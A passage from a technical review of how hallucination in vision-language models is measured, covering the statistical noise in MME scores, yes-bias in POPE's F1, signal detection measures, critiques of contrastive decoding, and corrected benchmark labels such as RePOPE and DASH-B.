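In 2023, five models tied for first place on the existence subtask with 195 points each. The subtask has 60 questions, so 195 means one wrong answer, which gives 98.33% accuracy and 96.67% accuracy+. The next five models had 190, which means two wrong answers on different images, so the top ten were within one answer of each other.

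Having so few images makes the scores uncertain. A model that gets both questions right for 70% of images, one right for 25% and neither for 5% has an expected score of 0.70 × 200 + 0.25 × 50 = 152.5. With 30 images, the standard error of that score is about 13 points. The standard error for the total of four such subtasks is about 27 points, so the 95% margin of error is more than 50 points.

Some gains are much too large to be noise, such as Woodpecker raising MiniGPT-4's total from 280 to 528. Many later gains are far smaller. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) reports the best average over the ten perception subtasks for LLaVA-1.5, at 148.5 compared with 147.0 for the model's ordinary output. That is 15 points in total, and ten of them come from the count subtask, where two answers can change the score by that much. On the four hallucination subtasks,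 the totals are 634 and 631, a gap smaller than the drop in score from one ordinary mistake.

Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise than the margin of error suggests, because both are tested on the same easy and hard images. The comparison depends on how often one method is right where the other is wrong. Patil and colleagues report this for RelCheck, which extends Woodpecker's approach with information about how objects relate to each other. RelCheck scored 630 and their version of Woodpecker scored 585, but the two differed on only 35 of the 240 questions. RelCheck was right on 21 of these and Woodpecker on 14. McNemar's test, a standard check on whether such a split could be chance, gives a p-value of about 0.31, meaning that two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 31% of the time.

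A net difference of seven answers became 45 points because of the way the score rewards complete pairs. Most of the gain was on position:

| Position subtask | Both right | One right | Neither right | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 11 images | 18 | 1 | 40 of 60 | 103.3 |
| RelCheck | 18 images | 9 | 3 | 45 of 60 | 135.0 |

RelCheck gave five more correct answers, which raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and completed seven more pairs, which raised accuracy+ by 23.3 points. It also answered both questions wrong for more images. On colour, both methods answered 50 of the 60 questions correctly, but RelCheck scored 3.3 points higher because two of its ten mistakes were about the same image.

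RelCheck may still be a real improvement. When Patil and colleagues removed the information about relations but kept the same language model for corrections, the total fell to 580 (McNemar's test, p = 0.025). This is better evidence for their idea than the 45-point lead over Woodpecker, which used a weaker language model for its corrections.

Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. Yin and colleagues report uncorrected totals of 300 for mPLUG-Owl, 280 for MiniGPT-4 and 448 for Otter, while the scores in the MME tables add up to 275, 242 and 483. The two papers share several authors, so the most likely explanation is that they used different model versions or prompts.

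The prompt and the marking rule can affect scores much more than that. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked models to describe the image before answering, and searched the reply for positive or negative words. Under this procedure, LLaVA-1.5's ordinary output scored 280 on the four subtasks, which is lower than random guessing. It scored 631 in the paper on Wiener filtering. A long description can easily contain a "no" that is unrelated to the question, so the marking may explain part of the gap.

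### Consistency as a stricter demand

Fu and colleagues argue that two correct answers about an image are better evidence of understanding than one, which could be a guess. They also found that changing a single word in a question could lead a model to contradict itself. Accuracy+ penalises this, but it adds little information when a model makes few mistakes. A model that gets three of 60 answers wrong has 95% accuracy, and its accuracy+ can only be 90% or 93.3%.

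Tests with more linked questions are more demanding. MMEvalPro (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has a similar name to MME but takes its questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista, using multiple-choice questions at school or university level. Annotators added two questions to each, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed to solve the problem. For a geometry problem, these might ask how many triangles are in the figure and which theorem applies. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly, a measure Huang and colleagues call Genuine Accuracy.

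The extra questions were added because models could do surprisingly well without seeing the images. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 53% of the original questions correctly from the text alone and 65% with the images. The image was unnecessary for 43% of the ScienceQA questions. Under Genuine Accuracy, GPT-4o scored 8% without images and 30% with them, so the stricter measure shows much more clearly whether a model has seen the images. Graduate students scored 73% on the original questions and 63% on the triplets.

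The score falls partly because getting three questions right is harder than getting one right, even for a perfectly consistent reasoner who sometimes errs. GPT-4o answered 63% of the individual questions correctly. If its successes were independent, it would get all three right about 25% of the time, not far below the actual 30%.

A correct final answer was weak evidence that GPT-4o had read the image correctly. On the MathVista problems, it answered 57% of the questions about the image correctly overall, and 54% for the problems it had solved. In the other two sources, too, it was no more likely to have read the image correctly when it had solved the problem. Students answered 96% of the image questions correctly for the MathVista problems they had solved.

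Newer models are far more accurate but still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants, and the strictest score requires a model to be right across the variants and across repeated tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. On the strictest score, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

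Random errors can cause a drop of this size without any unusual inconsistency in the model. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure still matters to anyone who wants to run a model unattended on many similar images, because a 3% error rate soon produces a mistake.

The benchmark also over-represents easy tasks that models find hard, because each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The 86% is therefore not an estimate for easy questions in general. Many of these tasks are visual. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colours of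 particular letters in a neon sign. MME's count and colour subtasks test similar skills, but a model only has to confirm or reject an answer, while these prompts require it to produce one.

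## Separating invented objects from a habit of answering yes

A model that wrongly says there is a fork in a photograph may have mistaken something else for a fork, or assumed that a dinner table must have one. Or it may just tend to say yes. People have this tendency too, and survey researchers call it acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions in a yes-or-no format significantly changed the answers of text-only models in English, German and Polish.

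A single wrong yes doesn't show whether a model detected an object that isn't there or just tends to answer yes, but other evidence about the model can help. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in POPE's adversarial set. If each yes meant that the model had detected the object, we would expect many invented objects in its captions, but only 11% of the objects in its short captions were invented. Li and colleagues still took its POPE score as a sign of severe hallucination. They did not check its answers against its captions, so we don't know what its yes answers meant.

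### What constant answers score

Programs that ignore the image altogether would get these scores:

| Strategy | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 | Absent objects accepted | Score on an MME subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 66.7 | 100% | 50 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50 | 50% | 75 |
| Always no | 50% | 0 | 0% | 50 |

On POPE, always answering yes gives 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7%. Answering yes at random to a share q of the questions gives an F1 of q ÷ (q + 0.5), which rises with q. Always answering no gives no true positives and an F1 of zero, although it is the only one of these three strategies that never invents an object.

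F1 also favours yes answers from models that do look at the image. It equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of yes answers plus the number of present objects. Changing an answer from no to yes adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the object is present. The change should therefore raise F1 whenever the probability that the object is present is more than half the current F1. For example, a model with an F1 of 86% should raise its score by saying yes to any object with more than a 43% chance of being present.

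MME's paired questions remove this advantage. A constant answer scores 50 whether it is yes or no. Random answers that are yes with probability q score 50 + 100q(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 0.5. MME therefore penalises a habit of saying yes and a habit of saying no equally, while POPE's F1 penalises a habit of saying no much more.

### Two models with the same F1

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, mainly correct POPE's labels, but their appendix also gives full counts for 17 models on the original labels. Here are two of them on the adversarial set, which has 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects:

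| | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | PaliGemma2-10B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Present objects confirmed | 1,368 | 1,177 |
| Absent objects accepted | 328 | 77 |
| Yes ratio | 56.5% | 41.8% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Llama accepted more than four times as many absent objects as PaliGemma2-10B, but the two have the same F1 because PaliGemma2-10B missed 191 more present objects. On the random set, F1 ranks LLaVA-NeXT-Llama fifth of the 17 models and PaliGemma2-10B sixteenth, although LLaVA-NeXT-Llama accepted 88 absent objects and PaliGemma2-10B only 12. Anyone who cares mostly about invented objects would rank PaliGemma2-10B higher.

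### Sensitivity and threshold

We can't tell from these counts whether PaliGemma2-10B is better at recognising that an object is absent or just more reluctant to say yes. Signal detection theory can separate the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. On POPE, the evidence for an object varies from question to question but tends to be stronger when the object is present. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for present and for absent objects, divided by the spread of the evidence. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

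d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of present objects that the model confirms (its recall), and F is its false positive rate. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with a d′ of 0 cannot tell present objects from absent ones. A negative c means the model leans towards yes, and a positive c means it leans towards no. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses these measures to test whether models can recognise the same animal in two photos. It equates a d′ of 1, 2 and 3 with balanced accuracies of 69%, 84% and 93%.

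For LLaVA-NeXT-Llama, H is 91.2% and F is 21.9%. Their z values are 1.35 and −0.78, which give a d′ of 2.13 and a c of −0.29. For PaliGemma2-10B, H is 78.5% and F is 5.1%. Their z values are 0.79 and −1.63, which give a d′ of 2.42 and a c of +0.42. PaliGemma2-10B is therefore somewhat better at telling present from absent objects, and it is biased toward answering no, while LLaVA-NeXT-Llama is biased toward answering yes.

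The threshold matters more than sensitivity here. If LLaVA-NeXT-Llama kept its own sensitivity but had PaliGemma2-10B's threshold, the theory predicts that it would accept about 103 absent objects instead of 328. PaliGemma2-10B accepts 77, so changing the threshold would remove most of the difference between the two models.

The same calculation gives two of the 2023 models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, roughly the same d′, about 1.5, although LLaVA's F1 on POPE's random set was about ten points lower. LLaVA answered no 139 times, and 136 of those answers were correct. Its d′ is a fragile estimate because it depends on the other three, where the object was present. With one such error, d′ would have been about 1.9, and with five, about 1.4. The formula fails for a model that never answers no, because z(100%) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* avoids this by adding 0.5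 to each count and 1 to each total.

### What the two numbers can and cannot separate

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that a model can hallucinate because it lacks knowledge, which is a failure of sensitivity, or because its threshold for answering is too low. The user gets a false answer either way, but a low threshold should be easier to fix, perhaps just by changing the prompt.

This only works if a prompt can move the threshold without changing sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by asking text-only models whether texts were AI-written and telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. The higher figure moved the threshold towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text whichever figure they saw. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, compared with 1.19 for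 the threshold. The theory therefore seems a reasonable approximation, at least for text. It also assumes that the evidence is equally spread for present and absent objects, and a single pair of rates is not enough to confirm this.

A low d′ can result from misperceiving the image or from expecting certain objects in a scene, and d′ alone cannot distinguish the two. If a model expects a fork on every dinner table, that expectation adds to its evidence for forks in particular, which lowers d′ just as mistaking a spoon for a fork would. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama's d′ is 2.92 on the random set and 2.13 on the adversarial set, where the absent objects are ones that would suit the scene.

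Its criterion also changes, from +0.11 to −0.29, even though the model confirmed the same number of present objects on both sets. A criterion is specific to a set of questions because it is measured from a midpoint that moves when the absent objects become more plausible. A model can therefore look biased towards no on one set and towards yes on another without having changed its threshold.

Scoring errors can even make a model appear to have a habit of saying yes. Jayakumar and Thilak found a faulty answer-parsing method that raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's measured yes ratio on the adversarial set from 45% to 76%, although the model's answers were the same.

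### Did contrastive decoding reduce hallucination?

Contrastive decoding methods are a popular way to reduce hallucination without retraining the model, and they are known largely for their POPE results. The model processes each question twice, once normally and once with a degraded input. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The degraded run is supposed to show how the model would answer from learned expectations alone, so that subtracting its scores leaves the contribution of the image. At the usual setting, the new score for each possible answer is twice its normal score minus its score from the degraded run.

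Suppose yes scores 1 point higher than no in the normal run and 3 points higher in the spoiled run, because the model is biased toward predicting a fork. The new margin is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, and the answer correctly changes to no.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B instead mostly said no when given a spoiled image. (Hao Yin is not the lead author of *Woodpecker*.) Its yes ratio on the random MSCOCO set was 28%, compared with 39% normally. Subtracting a strong no pushes the answer towards yes. If no leads by 1 point normally and by 4 with the spoiled image, the new margin for yes is 2 × (−1) + 4 = +2, so the answer becomes yes.

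They compared the methods with two sham treatments that could not plausibly improve the model's vision. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random set. The last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy and the yes ratio.

| Method | Accuracy | Yes ratio | Absent objects accepted | d′ |
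|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 4.5% | 2.55 |
| Sham: prompt asks for yes | 87.6% | 40.2% | 2.6% | 2.71 |
| Sham: close calls become yes | 89.6% | 44.2% | 4.6% | 2.67 |

VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points because the model missed fewer present objects, even though it accepted absent objects almost four times as often. The second sham did better than either real method. None of the four treatments raised d′, but small differences in d′ mean little, because even the sham that only moves the threshold lowered it slightly.

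On the adversarial GQA set, where the model already answered yes 54% of the time, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding helps only when a model is already biased towards no. This fits most of their results, but it is a little too simple, because VCD also lowered the accuracy of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B by half a percentage point on the adversarial MSCOCO set, even though it raised the yes ratio from 41.0% to 49.7%, close to the ideal 50%.

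A second source of misleading gains is the way the model picks its answer. It can choose the most probable word every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked about a cell phone that is not in the image, and gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Sampling would produce a wrong answer about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods include a filter that removes unlikely words, usually those less than a tenth as probable as the top word. Here the cut-off is 9.1%, so the filter removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly.

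Many papers compare contrastive decoding with plain sampling, so part of the reported gain comes from this filter. When Yin and colleagues tested the filter alone on GQA, it added an average of 1.4 points of accuracy across three models and three question sets, compared with 2.0 for VCD. That is about 70% of the gain, though they say the filter accounts for nearly all of it.

Results outside POPE also count against the methods. With greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 and raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

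Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* by measuring how far each method moves the balance between yes and no on individual questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes to 257 of POPE's MSCOCO questions. VCD moved 96.5% of those answers further towards yes, and the average shift was nearly as large as it was for the correct ones.

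They then replaced each method's adjustments with their average, applying the same shift to every question. If the individual adjustments contained useful information about the image, accuracy should have fallen. It rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for VCD and from 85.9% to 86.4% for SID, and fell by only 0.1 points for ICD. A constant shift chosen to maximise accuracy reached 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding.

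They also trained a simple classifier to predict from LLaVA's internal state whether an object was present. Given one wrong yes and one correct yes, the classifier rated the object in the correct one as more likely to be present about 88% of the time. So even when LLaVA said yes to an absent object, its internal state usually contained some sign that the object was absent. However, the classifier was trained on POPE's own labels and may have learned patterns in POPE's choice of objects.

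The evidence against VCD and SID as remedies for hallucination on POPE is strong, but the evidence against the many later variants is weaker because neither paper tested them. Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine corrections of their own, three of them contrastive, and none improved on the ordinary output. Researchers still publish new contrastive methods with POPE results, including *Mask What Matters* and *Beyond Logits* (2026).

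### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

POPE and MME give a model no good way to answer that it is unsure whether an image contains a fork. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring encourages hallucination in general. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

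The incentive is especially strong for yes-or-no questions, where even a blind guess is worth half a point on average. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

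which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but this doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 60% sure of a fork can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary marking, the same answer is worth 0.6 points. For yes-or-no questions, the target has to be above 50% to make any difference, because one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

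The arithmetic is sound, but its effect on real models is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different marking schemes to see whether they hallucinated less, and the incentive matters only to the extent that developers tune models to score well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal treats all wrong answers alike.

### Letting models reject every option

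HumbleBench lets models reject false suggestions. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used GPT-4-Turbo and an existing dataset of labelled photographs to write multiple-choice questions about objects, attributes and relations. Four team members then checked all 41,843 questions against the images and deleted 45% of them. Each of the remaining 22,831 questions has five options, the last of which is "None of the above". That option is correct for 14.6% of the questions.

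The table shows five of the 27 models. Tong and colleagues give d′ for GLM-4.1V-Thinking and Cambrian, and the other values follow from their published rates.

| Model | Correct when an option fits | Chose "none" when correct | Chose "none" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% | 1.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.8% | 52.4% | 4.9% | 1.72 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 78.6% | 43.5% | 4.2% | 1.56 |
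| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 38.4% | 3.1% | 1.57 |
| Cambrian | 53.9% | 65.3% | 28.6% | 0.96 |

Tong and colleagues emphasise that even the strongest models chose "none" for only about half of the questions where it was correct. But this rate depends on a threshold, just as recall does on POPE. Cambrian had the highest rate because it chose "none" so often, even for more than a quarter of the questions where another option was right. Qwen3-VL-235B looks much worse than Gemini-2.5-Pro at rejecting false options, but their d′ values are almost the same.

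The comparison with people has the same problem. Five annotators chose "none" 67.5% of the time when it was correct, compared with 52.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, the best model on the same questions. The annotators also chose "none" wrongly more often, 7.6% of the time compared with 3.3%. Tong and colleagues conclude that people are considerably more reliable at rejecting false options, but both sets of rates give a d′ of about 1.9. The 67.5% and 52.5% rates are each based on only 40 answers, so there could still be a real difference in either direction.

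Tong and colleagues added a prompt saying that it is better to choose "none" than to pick an option without clear visual evidence. Averaged over 20 open models, correct use of "none" rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but wrong use also rose, from 5.2% to 11.2%. The models did not get better at telling when "none" was correct, as average d′ fell slightly, from 1.15 to 1.02. The criterion moved towards "none" for 18 of the 20 models, so the prompt mainly changed how readily the models rejected the options, much as asking for yes changed LLaVA's answers on POPE.

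When the team replaced every photograph with random noise, the same 20 models chose "none" only 54% of the time on average, with rates from 13% for VILA1.5 to 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's high rate is striking because it often invented content about a black image in *To See or To Please*. The questions and images were different, but having an explicit "none" option may have helped.

In HumbleBench, "None of the above" is a definite claim that the other four options are wrong, and it is marked right or wrong like any other answer. A model that can't tell whether a distant shape is a dog or a cat therefore has no option that expresses this doubt, and its best strategy is still to guess.

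## When it is unclear whether the object is in the image

People sometimes disagree about whether an object is in an image. For example, whether a photograph of a teddy bear contains a bear depends on what one means by "bear". POPE still marks each answer right or wrong using the MSCOCO labels, which are inconsistent about such cases and sometimes clearly wrong.

### Relabelling POPE

Neuhaus and Hein published RePOPE, a corrected set of labels for POPE. Two people rechecked all 500 images and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each object in the questions. The three question sets share their "yes" questions, so these appear only once in the table.

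| POPE questions | Label correct | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", all sets | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels confuse an object with something similar or related. MSCOCO workers labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels mostly concern objects that are hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. A model that correctly answers "yes" about the carrot loses a point on POPE. The ambiguous cases depend on how the object is defined. Besides the teddy bear, they include an airport vehicle that might count as a car and a motorcycle that might count as a motorised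 bicycle.

POPE's sampling method helps explain why the errors are concentrated on the "yes" side. Each image has only a few labelled classes, and three of them become questions, so a mistaken label has a good chance of being used. An overlooked object is one of perhaps 75 unlabelled classes, and random sampling picks three of those, so the object has about a 4% chance of appearing in a question. Popular and adversarial sampling favour objects that are likely to be in the picture, so their "no" labels are less reliable.

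### How many apparent errors were errors

Correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of false positives for most models on the random set. InternVL2.5-26B, for example, went from 60 to 111. About 139 labels changed from "yes" to "no", so a model that had answered "yes" to the scooter question now had a false positive instead of a correct answer. The relative increase was large because the models had produced few false positives on this set before the correction.

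On the adversarial set, the same model's false positives fell from 361 to 317. The moved questions add the same number of false positives there, at least 51, so at most 266 of the original 361 remain. At least 95 of the model's apparent hallucinations, about a quarter, therefore concerned objects that were present or ambiguous.

A direct check of another model gave a higher figure. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) examined 137 POPE questions where PaliGemma, a small Google model, answered "yes" but the label was "no". The object was in the image in 25.5% of these cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

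Wrong labels also create false negatives. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a faster way to run models that zoom in on parts of an image. A small model answers first, and the system accepts its answer immediately if the model is at least 98% confident and proposes no region to zoom in on. On POPE, 3,899 answers met these conditions, and 234 were counted as wrong. In 225 of the 234, the model had answered that an object was absent when POPE labelled it present. RePOPE reversed the label for 137 of the 234 and removed another 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors.

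That result is striking, but the three sets share their "yes" questions, so the 225 denials are probably about 75 different questions, each counted three times. The denials are also very confident, and very confident answers are more likely than most to be right when they conflict with a label.

### How the ranking changed

Neuhaus and Hein ran 17 models on both sets of labels. The table shows F1 for five of these models, averaged over the three question sets.

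| Model | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | False positives, random | False positives, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) | 60 → 111 | 361 → 317 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) | 24 → 49 | 146 → 123 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) | 88 → 146 | 328 → 305 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) | 12 → 33 | 112 → 85 |
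| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) | 10 → 29 | 64 → 57 |

InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and PaliGemma2-3B rose from 14th to fourth. The drop in true positives implies that InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to about 73% of the 346 questions whose "yes" label was wrong or ambiguous, while PaliGemma2-3B answered yes to about 40%. POPE had scored those yes answers as correct. It had also counted PaliGemma2-3B's no answers to these questions as missed objects, and they made up about two thirds of the model's 305 apparent misses.

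The original scores were also close together, with 1.3 points between first and tenth place, so small changes were enough to reorder the models. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama and PaliGemma2-10B, which had almost the same adversarial F1 on the original labels, score 86.5 and 91.0 on the corrected ones.

Part of the change comes from the mix of questions. RePOPE has on average about 1,180 present and 1,549 absent objects per set, and the same false positive rate lowers F1 more when most objects are absent. If we keep each model's corrected recall and false positive rate but restore an even split, PaliGemma2-3B scores about 93.4 and InternVL2.5-26B about 93.0, a lead of 0.4 points instead of 1.6. The new mix also lowers the F1 of a model that always answers yes from 66.7 to about 60.

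Scores on the two label sets are therefore not comparable, and papers differ in which set they use. *Mask What Matters* uses the corrected labels for its MSCOCO results, while *ESC* (2026) describes POPE with its original 9,000 questions, of which RePOPE keeps 8,185.

### What deleting the ambiguous cases loses

RePOPE drops every ambiguous question. This makes the score less noisy, since both answers to a question like the teddy bear one are defensible and neither should be marked wrong. But it also removes the cases where an error could be partial. Calling an airport vehicle a car is a smaller mistake than reporting a car on an empty beach, but RePOPE doesn't score the first answer at all. The adversarial set, which best separates today's models, loses the most questions, 316 of its 3,000, compared with 226 in the random set.

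Another option is to record how far people disagree. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked at least 11 people to classify each object and kept the distribution of their answers as a "soft label". If seven of 11 people call the airport vehicle a car, its label is 64% car. Penquitt and colleagues use these labels to score object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, but the same calculation would work for a yes-or-no question. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% is 26 points away from the human 64% and scores 0.74, and one that gives it 30% is 34 points away and scores 0.66.

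Soft labels are also biased, because the annotators saw a suggested class for each object and tended to accept it. Asking "Is this a spoon?" evidently makes people, as well as models, more likely to say yes. For kitchen objects in MSCOCO, suggesting a class raised the share of people choosing it by 16.8 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 7.2. For animals, the effect was only 4.5 points.

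### Other datasets

The same team relabelled 5,000 MSCOCO images and found 40% more objects than the original labels list. For two datasets of street scenes, the increase was 60% in KITTI but only 5% in Cityscapes. Missing objects were by far the most common fault, and many of them were small. Leaving out small objects and requiring at least 80% agreement reduced the missing objects in MSCOCO from 44.1% of the original number to 7.3%.

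This seems to contradict RePOPE, where the "no" labels were more reliable, but the studies differ mainly in what they count. Penquitt and colleagues count every individual object, while POPE only uses whether a class is labelled in the image. If nineteen people in a crowd are labelled, a missing label for the twentieth doesn't affect POPE. If a picture has ten correctly labelled people and some parsley labelled as broccoli, only one label in 11 is wrong, but so is one of the two classes that POPE could use for a "yes" question.

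The relabelling lowered most detectors' scores on MSCOCO but left their ranking largely unchanged. The six detectors' scores spanned 28 points on the original labels, while the 17 models on POPE were within five points of each other, so label errors of a few per cent matter much more on POPE.

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) audited several sets of yes-or-no questions. They took the questions that at least 27 of 30 models had answered against the label, added a random sample of others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the images without seeing the labels or the models' answers. It judged 296 of the 340 disputed POPE labels to be wrong. A person checked a small sample and agreed with Claude on all eight of the flagged POPE questions they could decide.

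From this they estimate that 8.5% of POPE's labels are wrong or ambiguous. The estimate is rough because more than half of it is extrapolated from five suspect labels in a control sample of 92. RePOPE's figures come to 5.5% wrong and 9.1% ambiguous across the 9,000 questions.

The audit found errors in every set of questions, but at different rates. The estimated error rate was 1.0% for questions that people had written about MSCOCO objects. For questions about random objects, it was 5.2% on OpenImages and 1.1% on Objects365, two other large photo collections. It rose to 10.3% and 7.5% on sets made up mostly of questions about objects that the scene suggests but that are absent.

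On the harder OpenImages questions, removing the suspect labels cut the error rate of the model chosen by the best-performing method from 18.4% to 9.1%. The audit looked mainly at questions where the models disagreed with the label, so it was more likely to lower error rates than to raise them. Still, up to half of a good model's apparent errors may be due to faulty labels.

### Harder absent objects

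POPE is no longer difficult, even with correct labels. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and they suggest also using DASH-B, a benchmark with harder absent objects.

DASH, the method behind it, searches the web for photographs that mislead a particular model. A language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make the multimodal model report a given object, without naming the object. One version uses these descriptions as search queries. The other uses an image generator to turn them into pictures, and adjusts each picture until the multimodal model reports the object but an object detector does not find it. Both versions then look for similar real photographs in a huge collection of web images, keep those on which the model and detector disagree in the same way, and repeat the search and test with images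 similar to each one kept.

Augustin and colleagues found more than 950,000 such images for three models and 380 objects. Some of the associations are easy to understand, such as reporting a water cannon in pictures of fireboats, but others are odder, such as PaliGemma reporting a leopard in pictures of beads. In a sample that people checked, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, far fewer than among PaliGemma's false positives on POPE.

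DASH-B uses images that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that the object in question was absent from 1,341 of them, covering 70 objects. DASH-B also includes about as many images that do contain the objects.

| Model | Accuracy, DASH-B | Absent objects accepted, DASH-B | Absent objects accepted, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 68.9% | 59.1% | 2.7% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 55.2% | 5.1% |
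| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 39.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 23.3% | 7.3% |

PaliGemma2-3B, which gained so much from the corrected labels, accepted the fewest absent objects on POPE and the most on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini accepted the most on POPE and the fewest on DASH-B, though it gave a valid answer to only 77.5% of the POPE questions. The comparison may be unfair to PaliGemma2-3B, because the search for DASH-B's images targeted three models, one of which was its predecessor. Every DASH-B image used to test for an absent object had also already fooled two models, so a 59% error rate on these images is weak evidence of how often a model errs on ordinary photographs.

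Mohammad and Younis asked about absent objects in images that contain at least two things that usually appear with them. They chose these hard questions without regard to which models got them wrong. Among 21 models, the one with the lowest overall error on POPE did 3 to 21 points worse than the best model on test sets where 80% of the questions were of this kind. The model with the lowest false positive rate on POPE's adversarial set was within 1 point of the best on two of the three photo collections and within 2.5 points on the third.

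POPE's adversarial questions still provide useful information that a single overall score hides. However, most correct answers in these tests are "no", which favours a cautious model. On ordinary questions about random objects, the model with the low false positive rate was 4.5 points behind the best, while the model with the lowest overall error was 1.3 points behind.

### When the task invites invention

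Even when an object is clearly absent, mentioning it isn't always a mistake. If a user asks for a story about a photograph of a child, it may be appropriate to include a toy that isn't in the picture. In *VOPE*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on MSCOCO images with three tasks: describing the image, reasoning about what had just happened or was about to happen, and writing a story. They then asked each model whether the objects it had mentioned were in the image, which gives four possible outcomes.

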